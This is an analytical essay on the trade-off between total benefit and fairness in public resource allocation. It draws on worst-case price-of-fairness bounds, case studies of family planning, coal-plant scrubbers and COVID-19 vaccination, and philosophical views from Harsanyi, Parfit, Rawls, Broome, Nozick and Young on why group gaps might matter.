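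Without convexity, the share of total benefit lost to fairness can approach 100% even with two parties. Suppose one plan gives the first party 1 and the second nothing, another does the reverse, and the only other plan gives each party 0.01. Max-min fairness chooses the last plan and loses 98% of the maximum total. If the agency could toss a coin to choose between the first two plans, each party would get an expected 0.5 and the expected total would still be 1.

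*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* later showed that the 2011 formula for proportional fairness is exact only when the number of parties is a perfect square. For two parties, the largest loss is 6.7% of the total benefit, not 8.6%. This happens when the first town needs about 73% of the budget to reach its maximum. The largest possible total is then 1.27, but proportional fairness splits the budget equally and produces 1.185 (0.685 + 0.5). The max-min formula was already exact for parties with equal maximums.

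The correction is larger when the maximums are unequal. For maximums of 34 and 18 lives, as in districts A and B, the 2011 formula gives an upper bound of 32% on the price of max-min fairness, but the exact worst case is 24%. The price can be highest when one party could gain far more than all the others.

The actual loss in the eight-programme case is lower still. With lotteries, max-min fairness saves about 19.8 lives in A and 10.5 in B, which is 58% of the most each district could have had. Together that is 30.3 lives, 11% below the maximum total. Proportional fairness funds two programmes in each district and saves 30 lives, 12% below the maximum total. Its loss is smaller than that of max-min fairness in the worst case, but slightly larger here.

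A worst-case estimate of the loss in total benefit uses a few summary figures, such as the number of parties and the most each could gain, and assumes the least favourable set of options that fits them. The actual loss depends on how much one group loses for each gain to the other, which can't be determined from those figures. A low worst case therefore means the actual loss is also low, but when the worst case is high, the actual loss could still be small, and a decision-maker needs the actual trade-off frontier to find out.

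### A minimum share for each group

Donors and governments are more likely to require that some percentage of the people a programme serves come from a priority group than to ask for max-min fairness, which they rarely do. Marie Stopes International, a family-planning organisation, reported in 2019 that 70% of its clients lived in communities with the greatest need. *The price of imposing vertical equity through asymmetric outcome constraints* (Breugem and Van Wassenhove, 2022) studies how much total benefit is lost by imposing such targets, which it calls outcome constraints.

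Their general formula covers any number of groups, each with its own minimum share of the total benefit. For two groups, only one of which has a minimum, it becomes simple. Let s be the minimum share, and let r be the most the other group could gain divided by the most the priority group could gain. The price is then at most

rs/(1 + rs).

If both groups could gain equally and the priority group must receive everything, r and s are both 1 and the worst-case loss of total benefit is 50%. This loss occurs when the agency could otherwise have given both groups their maximum.

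If each district must receive half of the lives saved, the rule amounts to parity. For A and B, the general formula gives a worst-case loss of 34% of total benefit, and the actual loss with lotteries is 21%. Without lotteries the loss is 41%, which exceeds the formula's worst case because this formula also assumes a convex set.

Breugem and Van Wassenhove use an example about COVID-19 vaccines to show how misleading a worst case can be. They take the death rate in each age group as the benefit of a dose. The rate is 1,300 times as high at ages 65 to 74 as at ages 5 to 17, 3,200 times as high at 75 to 84 and 8,700 times as high at 85 and over. There are too few doses to cover any one group. The table compares the actual loss of total benefit with the worst-case loss when all doses are split equally among the priority groups.

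| Ages considered | Priority ages | Actual price | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 and over | 85 and over | 0% | 26.9% |
| 65 and over | 85 and over | 0% | 53.5% |
| 75 and over | 75 and over | 31.6% | 46.4% |
| 65 and over | 65 and over | 49.4% | 75.0% |

Giving every dose to people aged 85 and over already produces the largest total benefit, so that priority doesn't reduce the total. The worst-case loss still doubles when the calculation includes people aged 65 to 74, who get no doses under either plan. The example leaves out the effect of vaccination on the spread of the disease. Breugem and Van Wassenhove recommend using the formula for rough estimates and doing a full calculation when the estimate is high.

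### What a target cost in family planning

The same study measures how much total benefit is lost under a disparity limit at a large, unnamed family-planning organisation in one of the larger African countries. The organisation sends teams to remote or poor places and must decide how often to visit each site. The priority group is clients from the half of sites with the larger proportion of young clients. Region A is fairly urban, and region B is remote and poor.

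| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | 300 | 400 |
| Clients per visit, priority sites | 28 | 22 |
| Clients per visit, other sites | 32 | 18 |
| Young clients, priority sites | 15% | 15% |
| Young clients, other sites | 5% | 5% |

Repeat visits to a site reach fewer new clients. Breugem and Van Wassenhove model a weak form of this effect, where doubling the visits brings in about 70% more clients, and a strong form, where it brings in about 20% more. Requiring every client to come from a priority site reduced total benefit by 10% to almost 50%.

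The averages in the table are enough to reproduce that range approximately. The next table shows the results of applying the study's equations as if all sites of one kind were identical.

| Region and fall in returns | Priority share with no target | Price of an 80% target | Price of a 100% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, weak | 37% | 11% | 22% |
| A, strong | 46% | 31% | 45% |
| B, weak | 69% | 1% | 9% |
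| B, strong | 57% | 19% | 35% |

In region B with weakly falling returns, a donor could require up to 69% of clients to come from priority sites without reducing the total number of clients, because the plan with the largest total already reaches 69%. Raising the requirement from 69% to 80% reduces the total by 1%, and raising it to 100% reduces it by another 8%. A donor who sees only the target cannot tell at what point the total starts to fall faster.

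A disparity limit reduces total benefit more when priority sites have fewer clients per visit, as in region A, when returns fall sharply, or when visits to priority sites are more expensive. Sharply falling returns increase the loss because the teams lose a lot by crowding their visits into half of the sites. Breugem and Van Wassenhove recalculated the loss for region B, where returns fall weakly, assuming that a visit to a priority site costs two or five times as much as a visit elsewhere. On the simplified equations, the loss from a 100% target rises from 9% to 32% at twice the cost and 64% at five times the cost.

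The target is also a poor proxy for reaching young women, since 85% of clients even at priority sites are not young. In region A with strongly falling returns, the plan with no target reaches about 15% more young clients than the plan that visits only priority sites, because it reaches many more people overall. With weakly falling returns, the priority-only plan in that region reaches about a third more young clients than the plan with no target. A donor who cares about young women would do better to count them directly.

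### What fairness cost in scrubbers

A disparity limit can also require extra money, if a decision-maker wants a smaller gap but refuses to let a group's benefit fall. *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (Kim, Nethery and colleagues, 2026) estimates this extra spending for scrubbers, which remove at least 90% of the sulphur dioxide from a coal plant's emissions. The data cover 459 American coal plants and 2,213,471 people in 35,036 ZIP codes who were enrolled in 2005 in Medicare, the public health insurance that mainly serves older people. Scrubbers at every plant would cost an estimated $48.8 billion, which is the full budget in the paper's calculations.

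Kim and colleagues combine two models. One uses wind and weather data to estimate how much pollution from each plant reaches each ZIP code, and the other estimates how much a given reduction in exposure lowers the death rate there. They then compare the quarter of ZIP codes where poverty among Medicare enrollees is highest to the other three quarters. About 99% of possible scrubbers would reduce deaths overall, but the high-poverty group would benefit less.

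A scrubber cleans the air everywhere downwind, so a planner cannot clean the air of one group alone. Kim and colleagues therefore look for the plan with the smallest gap in benefit between groups among the plans on the frontier, where no group can gain without another losing. They repeat the search at several budget levels, once assuming that no plant had a scrubber and once with the scrubbers in place in 2005.

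| Starting point | Share of the full budget at which the search found no fair plan | Smallest share at which it found one |
|---|---|---|
| No scrubbers | 10% ($4.9 billion) | 12% ($5.9 billion) |
| Scrubbers of 2005 | 10% to 20% | 30% ($14.6 billion) |

The 2005 scrubbers fit within 12% of the full budget, so a planner starting from scratch could have had a fair plan for about the same money. A planner who must keep the existing scrubbers needs far more, because new ones must first make up for the gap the old ones created.

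The thresholds are approximate because the search covered only a few budget levels. The first could lie anywhere between 10% and 12%, and the second anywhere between 20% and 30%. It is also odd that the search failed at all, because at any budget some plan on the frontier must have the smallest gap. The most likely reason is that the search compares plans with a standard that a small budget can't meet, in which case the thresholds depend partly on the method. Kim and colleagues also give no margins of error for the plans.

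The fair plans narrow the gap partly by doing less for the low-poverty group. Kim and colleagues therefore added a requirement that this group do at least as well as it would under the plan with the largest total benefit at a given budget.

| Floor for the low-poverty group | Budget needed for a fair plan |
|---|---|
| What it would gain from the largest-total plan at 20% of the full budget | at least 30% |
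| What it would gain from the largest-total plan at 50% of the full budget | at least 60% |

In both cases the floor costs about another tenth of the full budget, or $4.9 billion. The fair plan with a floor also leaves a larger gap than the one without, especially when the floor is higher. An agency that objects to levelling down can use these figures to decide whether the floor is worth the money.

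### When the conflict is small or absent

A limit doesn't reduce total benefit if the plan with the largest total already satisfies it, as with the 69% share in region B, or if every efficient plan has the same total. For example, a clinic with 100 identical doses that do equal good for any of 1,000 patients can divide them between groups in any way without changing the total. Bertsimas and colleagues mention a mathematical condition that guarantees equal totals, but consider it too narrow to be of much practical use. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* cites work that found a small loss in the standard model of kidney exchange, where patients swap incompatible donors.

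More often, the conflict seems to disappear because the agency's current plan is not on the frontier. Kim and colleagues found that the scrubbers of 2005 saved fewer lives than the best plan for the same money, and were also more unequal than the fair plan. An agency that moves from such a plan to the frontier can increase total benefit, equality or both. The price of fairness doesn't show this gain, because it compares every plan with the best possible total rather than with the agency's current plan.

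A fairer allocation can also save more lives, as COVID-19 vaccination in the United States shows. Death rates rose steeply with age, but they were also much higher among Black, Indigenous and other people of colour, who are younger on average than white people. In *Geographically targeted COVID-19 vaccination is more equitable and averts more deaths*, Wrigley-Field and colleagues (2021) studied California and Minnesota, which have very different populations. They found that schedules based on age alone favoured older white people over younger people of colour at higher risk, and that adding high-risk places to the criteria was fairer and prevented more deaths.

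Total benefit can rise while group disparity falls. For example, suppose there are 3,000 doses and four groups of 1,000 people each, and that a dose always prevents death.

| | Deaths without vaccine, aged 75 and over | Deaths without vaccine, aged 65 to 74 |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk area | 60 | 24 |
| Low-risk area | 20 | 4 |

An age-based schedule vaccinates everyone aged 75 and over, then divides the last 1,000 doses equally between the younger groups. It prevents 94 deaths and leaves 12 deaths in the high-risk area and 2 in the low-risk area. A schedule based on both age and place gives the last 1,000 doses to the younger group in the high-risk area. It prevents 104 deaths and leaves no deaths in the high-risk area and 4 in the low-risk area. The gap between the areas falls from 10 deaths to 4. Age alone is a crude estimate of benefit, and in this case its errors mostly harmed people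 in the high-risk area.

In Kenya, Haushofer and colleagues found a conflict between helping the most deprived households and helping those with the most to gain, even with detailed predictions for each household. Better prediction can show how large such a conflict is but cannot remove it.

### What lowers the price

**A larger budget** helps under some limits and hurts under others. The table shows results for the eight-programme case as the number of programmes the agency can fund changes.

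| Programmes it can fund | Largest total | Price of funding equal numbers | Price of saving equal numbers of lives, with lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 16% | 23% |
| 4 | 34 | 12% | 21% |
| 6 | 45 | 7% | 20% |
| 8 | 52 | 0% | 31% |

With enough money for all eight programmes, requiring equal numbers of programmes doesn't reduce the total number of lives saved, since the agency funds everything in both districts. Requiring equal lives saved reduces the total by more than it did with a smaller budget, because B's programmes can save only 18 lives and the agency must leave good programmes in A unfunded. Singh and colleagues likewise found in their study of restaurant inspections that the effect of extra resources depends on which gap is measured. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, where scrubbers helped one group and mostly harmed the other, a bigger budget also widened the gap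 under the plan with the largest total benefit.

**Better estimates of benefit** help an agency choose the best candidates within each group. Suppose it knows only the average for each district, 8.5 lives saved per programme in A and 4.5 in B. If it picks two programmes in each district at random, it can expect to save 26 lives, 24% fewer than the 34 it would save by funding all four in A. If it can tell which programmes are best, funding two in each district saves 30 lives, 12% fewer than funding all four in A.

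Better estimates can also reveal a loss of total benefit that nobody had noticed. An agency that believed all eight programmes were equally good would think equality didn't reduce total benefit. The estimation method matters too. Haushofer and colleagues report in their 2022 version that a planner using simpler prediction models could reach different conclusions about whom to target.

**Cheaper delivery to the group that costs more to serve** reduces the total benefit lost to a disparity limit. If a priority visit in region B cost the same as an ordinary visit instead of twice as much, a 100% target would reduce total benefit by 9% instead of 32%. Money spent on a local clinic or a better road may therefore do more for equality than a stricter target. Relaxing a second limit can also help. In He and colleagues' study of school funding, allowing unequal chances of treatment greatly reduced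 the benefit lost to a tight limit on outcomes.

**Combining ways of screening applicants** helps when an agency cannot tell who needs the resource most. A lottery treats everyone equally but gives much of the resource to people with little need. A fee discourages people with little need, but also the poor. The agency could also impose an ordeal, such as a long wait or a tiresome form. Tokarski (2025), in *Equitable screening*, asks which of these methods can satisfy a strict rule that equally deserving people must have equal access. In his model, people are more deserving if they value the resource more or are poorer.

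Suppose an agency thinks that well-off applicants should get the good if their need is at least 6 on some scale, and poor applicants if theirs is at least 4, but it cannot observe need or wealth. Paying $10 is a burden of 1 point for the well-off and 2 for the poor, while waiting an hour is a burden of 2 points for the well-off and 1 for the poor. People apply if their need at least equals the burden.

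| What applicants must do | Well-off people apply if need is at least | Poor people apply if need is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $60 | 6 | 12 |
| Wait four hours | 8 | 4 |
| Choose between the two | 6 | 4 |

No fee works alone, because the poor would always have to be twice as needy as the well-off before they applied. Waiting alone favours the poor too much, because the well-off would have to be twice as needy as the poor rather than one and a half times as needy. If applicants can choose between the fee and the wait, each group takes the option that burdens it less, and the agency can set the two cut-offs separately.

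With many levels of wealth, the menu must also include combinations of a smaller fee and a shorter wait. Tokarski proves that such menus can achieve any allocation that depends only on how deserving people are and never gives more deserving people less. If the agency can observe wealth, it needs only one instrument, because it can set a different fee or wait for each wealth level.

Some existing schemes resemble these menus. Drivers on the Illinois Tollway can pay standard tolls or open an account for a discount, and low-income households can apply for further help by documenting their income. Australians with a minor emergency can wait at a free public hospital or pay to be seen quickly at an urgent care clinic.

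The result holds only if the ordeal is easier for the poor than for the rich. Tokarski cites a Kenyan experiment in which requiring people to travel to a distant office screened them differently from charging a fee, in a way that suggests richer households value their time more. He also cites evidence that the American application for student aid, which has over 100 questions, mostly discourages low-income applicants, so a form like that would make matters worse.

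Tokarski's rule covers who gets the good but not what they go through to get it. Poor applicants lose the hours they spend waiting and nobody gains from them, whereas a fee gives the agency money to spend. An agency that compares a menu with a lottery should subtract the loss of those hours from the total benefit before deciding which option gives up less benefit.

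## Why accept a smaller total for a smaller gap?

Philosophers disagree about the moral question of whether a smaller gap is worth a loss of total benefit, even when only two people are involved. Thomas Nagel imagined a parent with one healthy child and one with a painful disability. The family can move to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish, or to a city, where the other child could get special treatment. The healthy child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city.

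Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, illustrates a choice like this with numbers. In one outcome the better-off person is at 20 and the worse-off person at 10, and in the other they are at 25 and 9. Someone who adds up benefits prefers the second, by 34 to 30. In Nagel's example the worse-off person is a disabled child, and he thinks it more urgent to help that child, although other considerations might outweigh that urgency. There are several ways to defend his choice, and each leads to a different rule for an agency with two districts.

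To apply these rules to the eight-programme case, suppose again that each district has 1,000 people at risk and that, without any programme, 40 would die in A and 50 in B.

### The largest sum

Utilitarians think the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, so they fund all four programmes in A and save 34 lives. They can still object to a gap because of its effects. Inequality can cause conflict and envy, for example, and money often does more good for people who have little. But a utilitarian who has counted these effects has no further reason to narrow the gap.

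The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding up in a 1955 paper about choices with uncertain results. He assumed that each person's preferences follow the axioms of expected utility theory. This means that we can give each outcome a number, its utility, and that the person prefers whichever option has the highest average utility once each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. He assumed that society's preferences follow the same axioms. His third assumption was that if everyone is indifferent between two options, society is too. Harsanyi proved that society must then score outcomes by a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

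W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ.

Treating everyone impartially makes the weights equal, provided that we can compare one person's utility with another's.

A case with two people shows why the theorem holds. Suppose society can either toss a coin to decide which of Ann and Ben gets a utility of 1 and which gets 0, or give each of them ½ for certain. Each person's average utility is ½ either way, so both are indifferent and society must be too. Society values a coin toss at the average value of its two results, so the two unequal results must be, on average, exactly as good as the equal one. A score that adds up the square roots of utilities breaks this rule, because it gives 1 to each unequal result and 1.41 to the equal one.

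The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that utility in Harsanyi's theorem only describes how people choose under risk and need not measure how well off they are. Suppose people would accept 25 healthy years for certain instead of a coin toss between 0 and 100. Their utility is then like the square root of healthy years, so an equal split of the years gives the highest total utility. Someone can therefore accept the theorem and still think that an extra year matters more to a person who has few.

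### Extra weight for the worse off

Parfit calls the idea that "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are" the Priority View. Prioritarians, who hold this view, care about how badly off a person is in absolute terms. Parfit compares this with altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, but they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. Likewise, a prioritarian thinks that helping a poor person matters just as much if there are no rich people.

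The view supports a weight, and the legal scholar Matthew Adler worked it out as a formula in *Well-Being and Fair Distribution* (2012). The formula puts each person's lifetime well-being through a function that rises more and more slowly, then adds up the results. One such family of functions is u^(1−α)/(1−α), where u is one person's well-being. Bertsimas and his co-authors used the same family for whole parties.

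In the eight-programme case, everyone the agency could save would otherwise die. If their lives have been equally good and equally long, a prioritarian has no reason to favour either district and chooses the same plan as a utilitarian. Suppose instead that the people who would die in A have had 50 good years and those in B only 30, and that anyone saved gets 20 more. Saving a life then takes someone from 50 to 70 good years in A, and from 30 to 50 in B.

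| α | Value of saving a life in B, compared with A | Lives saved in A | Lives saved in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 34 | 0 | 34 |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 27 | 6 | 33 |
| 1.5 | 1.88 | 19 | 11 | 30 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 10 | 15 | 25 |

B gets extra weight here because its people would die younger. If the people in A were the younger ones, the extra weight would go to A, even though fewer people die there. A prioritarian has no direct reason to limit disparity, but a limit might serve as a shortcut if the agency can't measure how badly off each person is.

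The theory doesn't determine α. Parfit admits that a prioritarian must use judgement to decide how large a benefit to the better-off would outweigh a smaller one to the worse-off. The table helps with this, because someone unsure about α can ask whether saving 11 people in B is worth losing 15 in A.

### Objecting to the gap itself

Egalitarians, in Parfit's sense, think it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Almost all of them also think that more benefit is better, since equality alone gives no reason to prefer a world where everyone is well off to one where everyone is equally badly off. Parfit compares three outcomes:

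| Outcome | Half the people are at | The other half are at | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 199 | 200 | 199.5 |
| 3 | 101 | 200 | 150.5 |

Utilitarians rank the first outcome last, and people who care only about equality rank it first. Most people who care about both put it between the other two. A disparity limit of 50 would reproduce this ranking, because it allows the second outcome and forbids the third. But a limit treats all gaps within it as equally acceptable and rules out any wider gap, whatever the total. An agency maximizing total benefit under the same limit would prefer half the people at 126 and half at 175 to everyone at 150, accepting a gap of 49 to gain an average of half a unit per person. It would also choose everyone at 150 over half at 160 and half at 211, although everyone would be better off with the unequal outcome. People who value both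 equality and total benefit therefore have more reason to use a penalty that grows with the gap.

In the eight-programme case, such an egalitarian might penalise a plan for each death in B beyond the number in A. If the penalty per extra death is up to 7/13 of a life saved, the best plans are the same as under the earlier penalty on A's lead in lives saved. Between 7/13 and 1, the new penalty still favours funding A's best programme and B's best three, which save 25 lives and leave 30 deaths in A and 35 in B, whereas the earlier penalty would lead the agency to fund only B's programmes. Above 1, the agency would start letting people in A die without saving any more people in B, which raises the levelling-down objection.

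Larry Temkin, one of the main defenders of the view that inequality is bad in itself, holds that it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own. Egalitarians and prioritarians often recommend the same policies, but in *Equality, priority or what?*, Temkin (2003) argues that priority is no substitute for equality, because giving extra weight to the worse-off does not capture how people fare compared with one another.

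Parfit's Divided World helps to separate these views. An ocean divides the world's people into two halves, and neither half knows that the other exists. Either one half is at 100 and the other at 200, or everyone is at 140. An egalitarian who thinks that inequality is bad wherever it occurs can prefer 140 for everyone, despite the lower average. A prioritarian can too, but only by giving fairly strong priority to the worse-off. With the family of functions above, α must exceed about 1.2.

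Other egalitarians would see nothing unjust in the Divided World, because nobody caused the inequality or could have prevented it. Parfit calls their view deontic because it concerns how people ought to act, not which outcomes are good. Someone who hands out publicly owned goods, for example, may have a duty to give equal shares, since unequal ones might result from favouritism. In the eight-programme case, an agency with that duty would probably fund two programmes in each district, because it controls the money but did not cause the difference in death rates. Of the views so far, this one comes closest to supporting a strict limit, which would apply to what the agency hands out.

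Deontic egalitarians' conclusions depend heavily on whom they include in the comparison. Parfit notes that those who oppose inequality only within their own community may favour less redistribution worldwide than utilitarians do, because the largest inequalities are between countries.

### The worst position and a decent minimum

John Rawls asked, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their place in it. Harsanyi had already used a similar idea, supposing that people would have an equal chance of being anyone, and concluded that they would choose the society with the highest average utility. Rawls thought that people in this situation would have no basis for assigning probabilities. They would be choosing once, for their whole lives, and some possible outcomes would be intolerable. He concluded that they would protect themselves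 against the worst position.

Rawls's difference principle permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged, and equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity take priority over it. It resembles max-min fairness, which makes the worst-off party's result as good as possible. If the agency applied max-min to lives saved, it would fund two programmes in each district, because no plan saves more than 11 lives in both. Applied to survival rates, max-min would lead it to fund one programme in A and three in B. Neither rule limits the gap, so both would allow a plan that saved another thousand lives in A as long as B did no worse.

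Rawls intended the difference principle for the basic structure of society, not for decisions like the agency's. Young (2003), in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, summarises this structure as including the legal system, markets, property and the family. In a 1974 article, Rawls explicitly excluded small-scale cases such as how a doctor should treat patients. Max-min would require the doctor to spend everything on a slight improvement for the sickest patient, even if the same money could cure a hundred others. The agency can therefore appeal to Rawls when it asks whether taxes, schools and health care together leave the poorest as well off as possible, but he gives it no direct reason to apply max-min to each year's grants.

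Sufficientarians think what matters is whether people have enough. In *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes ten people who each need five units of a medicine to survive, when there are only 40 units. Sharing it equally would give each person four units and everyone would die, while giving five units each to eight people would save those eight. Frankfurt thinks inequality among people who all have enough doesn't matter morally in itself.

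In *Equality, priority, and compassion*, Crisp (2003) objects to the Priority View because it may favour a small benefit to someone already well off over a much larger benefit to people who are slightly better off still. Crisp's best-known example is a choice between giving fine wine to the rich or to the super-rich of Beverly Hills. Crisp would give priority only to people badly off enough to deserve compassion.

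Both arguments support a floor. In the eight-programme case, the result depends on what counts as enough:

| Most deaths per 1,000 that count as "enough" protection | Lives saved in A | Lives saved in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 27 | 6 | 33 |
| 40 | 19 | 11 | 30 |
| 35 | 10 | 15 | 25 |

If the standard is 30 deaths, no plan meets it in both districts, because B would need to save 20 lives and its programmes can save only 18. An agency that wanted as many people as possible to have enough would then fund all four programmes in A and none in B. A standard that is too high can therefore work against the people it is meant to protect, unless the agency also has a rule for those who will fall short.

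### Claims and side constraints

The views so far all rank outcomes or divide up shares. Two other philosophers think the agency also has to consider what it owes to particular people, which makes it harder to justify giving up fairness for a larger total.

In *Fairness* (1990), John Broome distinguishes claims, which are owed to a person, from other reasons for giving someone a good. A hospital might give its last dose to a surgeon because the surgeon will save others. That may be a good reason, but it doesn't mean the hospital owes the surgeon the dose. A patient's need, by contrast, can give the patient a claim. Broome argues that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If the hospital merely weighed claims against each other, people with slightly stronger claims would get everything.

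If the 90 people who would die in the two districts have equal claims to rescue, proportional satisfaction means saving the same share of the 40 in A as of the 50 in B. No selection of whole programmes does this, but a lottery can. The agency funds A's best programme and B's best three with a probability of about 84%, and otherwise funds two in each district. It can then expect to save 28.7% of each group, or about 25.8 lives in all. Broome also thinks that a lottery gives some satisfaction to claims that the agency cannot meet. He accepts that saving more people can outweigh unfairness, so his theory does not require the agency to use this lottery, but the people who lose out have still been treated unfairly.

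Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) leaves less room for trade-offs. He treats rights as side constraints, which restrict what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, so nobody may violate one person's rights even to prevent several similar violations by others. Nozick also rejects the question of what distribution would be best, because most goods already belong to someone. Parfit sets this objection aside by discussing only goods that nobody has a special claim to. For Nozick, the right choice in the eight-programme case depends on where the agency got the money and what it promised, not on the numbers. If donors gave the money for B, the agency may not spend it in A, however many more lives that would save.

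The word "constraint" therefore means different things to a philosopher and to an operations researcher. A disparity limit is a constraint in the mathematical sense because the agency excludes every plan that breaks it. But if the agency chose a limit of 8 after seeing that it would save only four fewer lives, and would have chosen a looser limit if the loss had been fourteen, it was trading lives against a smaller gap. A philosopher's side constraint does not loosen as the loss grows, at least until the loss is catastrophic, a case that Nozick left open. An agency can tell which kind of rule it has by asking whether it would keep the same limit if the loss doubled.

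Side constraints also differ from disparity limits in that they restrict acts rather than results. If a flood in B destroyed a clinic and widened the gap in lives saved, the agency would exceed its limit but would not have violated anyone's rights. The two can even conflict. Someone who thinks that an official must never sort people by race will object to a separate cut-off for each racial group, which is often the way to keep within a disparity limit with the smallest loss in total benefit.

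### Why compare groups?

Most of the plans above that favour B depend on comparing districts. If we instead compare all 2,000 people, and they differ only in whether they survive, utilitarians, prioritarians, egalitarians and supporters of max-min would all rank funding only A first. The people who die are the worst off, and funding only A leads to the fewest deaths. It also produces the least inequality between individuals. To defend a plan that helps B, one needs to show that something matters besides who lives and who dies, such as the risk each person faced or the way the gap arose.

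The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that comparing groups exposes injustice that we miss if we look at people one at a time. In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, she borrows an image from the philosopher Marilyn Frye. Someone who examines a birdcage one wire at a time can't see why the bird doesn't fly away, because only the arrangement of all the wires explains it. A person's difficulties can likewise look like a series of accidents and choices until we compare them with other people's.

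Young's example is racial segregation in American cities. Discrimination confines many people of colour to certain neighbourhoods. Owners there neglect their buildings, investors stay away and politicians respond more readily to richer areas, so schools and other services get worse. Employers close or move to distant suburbs. Many of those involved intend no harm, but together they leave children in these neighbourhoods with poor schooling and few job prospects.

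In her 2003 lecture, Young distinguishes this kind of disadvantage from bad luck. Her example is Sandy, a single mother with a steady job, whose landlord sells the building. Sandy finds a flat she can afford, but she has spent her savings on a car to get to work and can't pay the three months' rent that landlords require in advance. Young writes that being struck by lightning is bad luck, but a shortage of cheap housing is a predictable result of how markets and planning work. She regards it as an injustice even though no single person is to blame.

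The agency's estimates of lives saved may be lower for B because the roads there are bad and nurses prefer to work in A. If so, ranking programmes by lives saved makes past neglect a reason for further neglect. In *Status Inequality and Social Groups*, Young endorses a related point by the legal scholar Owen Fiss that treating people equally when they start from very different positions can reinforce inequality. The argument from neglect is weaker where a gap has nothing to do with how society treats the groups. If B's programmes save fewer lives only because the local strain of a disease resists treatment, the gap between the districts is not evidence of injustice.

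Past wrongs give a more specific reason to compare groups. *Inequalities in health* cites slavery and segregation as part of the history that helps explain present differences in health between racial groups in the United States. If past injustice caused a gap, the disadvantaged group may have a claim to repair. Suppose that 40 people would die in B, the same number as in A, if earlier governments had not denied B clinics. One could argue that the agency owes B ten lives and so should fund two programmes in each district. This reasoning supports a floor, because the size of the debt depends on the harm done, not on how well A is doing now.

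Even Nozick accepted a version of this argument. He thought people who hold goods because of past injustice may have to give them up, and suggested that a rough rule for correcting such injustice might be to make whichever group ends up worst off as well off as possible.

Individualists reply that an average can conceal the people who need help most. Suppose everyone in one group of 1,000 can expect 70 years of healthy life, while in another group of 1,000, half can expect 85 years and half only 55. Both averages are 70, so the gap is zero and the groups satisfy any disparity limit. A programme that adds five years for the people at 55 would raise the second group's average to 72.5. A limit of two years on the gap would therefore forbid a programme that helps the worst-off people and harms nobody.

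The programme reduces inequality between individuals, however. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the overall mean, falls from 112.5 to about 80. An agency that wants to reduce this inequality should therefore welcome the programme, even though a limit on the group gap would rule it out.

Past wrongs also didn't harm everyone in a disadvantaged group, and some people outside it suffered as much from other causes. A doctor with two patients who have the same kidney disease doesn't usually put one first because polluted water caused that patient's illness. In *Inequality in Political Philosophy and in Epidemiology*, the philosopher Nir Eyal calls the disagreement an egalitarian "divorce". Philosophers and economists usually compare individuals, while epidemiologists and sociologists compare groups. Eyal thinks group gaps are useful to measure but not unfair in themselves.

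The two sides debated this at the World Health Organization (WHO) around 2000. In *Defining and measuring health inequality*, Gakidou, Murray and Frenk proposed measuring how healthy life expectancy varies from person to person. They reasoned that health is part of well-being, so inequality in health matters whether or not it is related to income or class. In *Response to P. Braveman et al*, Murray and his co-authors add that if researchers compare only education groups, for example, any inequality unrelated to education "will simply not be measured". They would measure the whole distribution first and then use education, income and occupation to explain it.

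Braveman, Krieger and Lynch (2000), in *Health inequalities and social inequalities in health*, reply that measuring differences between individuals only delays the need to compare groups. After finding that health varies greatly between individuals, we still have to ask how the healthy differ from the unhealthy. A gap between education groups suggests where to look and identifies people a programme could reach. Braveman and colleagues agree that a doctor should care equally about every patient's suffering, but they argue that public bodies must take account of groups with more illness and less political influence, because others easily overlook their needs.

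Inequality can rise between groups while falling between individuals. *Utility and limitations of measures of health inequities* recounts that the Black Report found that inequality in deaths between social classes in England and Wales rose from 1955 to 1972. Other researchers compared individual lifespans over the same period and concluded that inequality had fallen. Both findings can be correct. Suppose that half of the working class initially die at 30 and half at 80, while half of the professional class die at 34 and half at 80. Later, half of the working class die at 60 and half at 76, while half of the professional class die at 66 and half at 82. The gap between the class averages has grown from 2 years to 6, while the range across individuals has shrunk from 50 years to 22.

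Gakidou and colleagues don't accept the second conclusion either. They attribute the apparent fall in inequality to a general tendency for ages at death to bunch together as death rates fall. They prefer to compare the lifespans people can expect given the risks they face. Nobody can observe an individual's risk, so they have to compare groups. Gakidou, Frenk and Murray cite an analysis of US counties by age, sex and race that found a range of 41.3 years in life expectancy, almost as wide as the range between countries. Finer groups approximate individual risk better, but any grouping misses some of the variation.

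The disagreement is therefore smaller in practice than in principle. Young herself denies that a group is anything more than its members and their relations to one another, and she accepts that some people do well despite the obstacles. If everyone in B faces a 5% risk of death and everyone in A a 0.6% risk, the gap between the districts is also the inequality in individual risk. The two approaches give different answers when risk varies a lot within a group, as in the example with life expectancies of 55 and 85. Group gaps are good evidence of where to look for unfairness, but a limit on the gap between averages is a poor rule unless the agency also checks what happens to the worst-off members of each group.

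### Is an equal chance enough?

Gakidou and colleagues want to equalise the risks people face and leave aside differences due to chance. They compare two populations that both have an average healthy life expectancy of 56.5 years. In the first, everyone faces the same risks and has the same expectation, but by luck alone people's healthy lifespans range from 1 year to 110. In the second, people's expectations range from 47 to 82 years. Actual healthy lifespans are spread almost as widely in the first population as in the second, but Gakidou and colleagues think most people would agree that the second is much more unequal.

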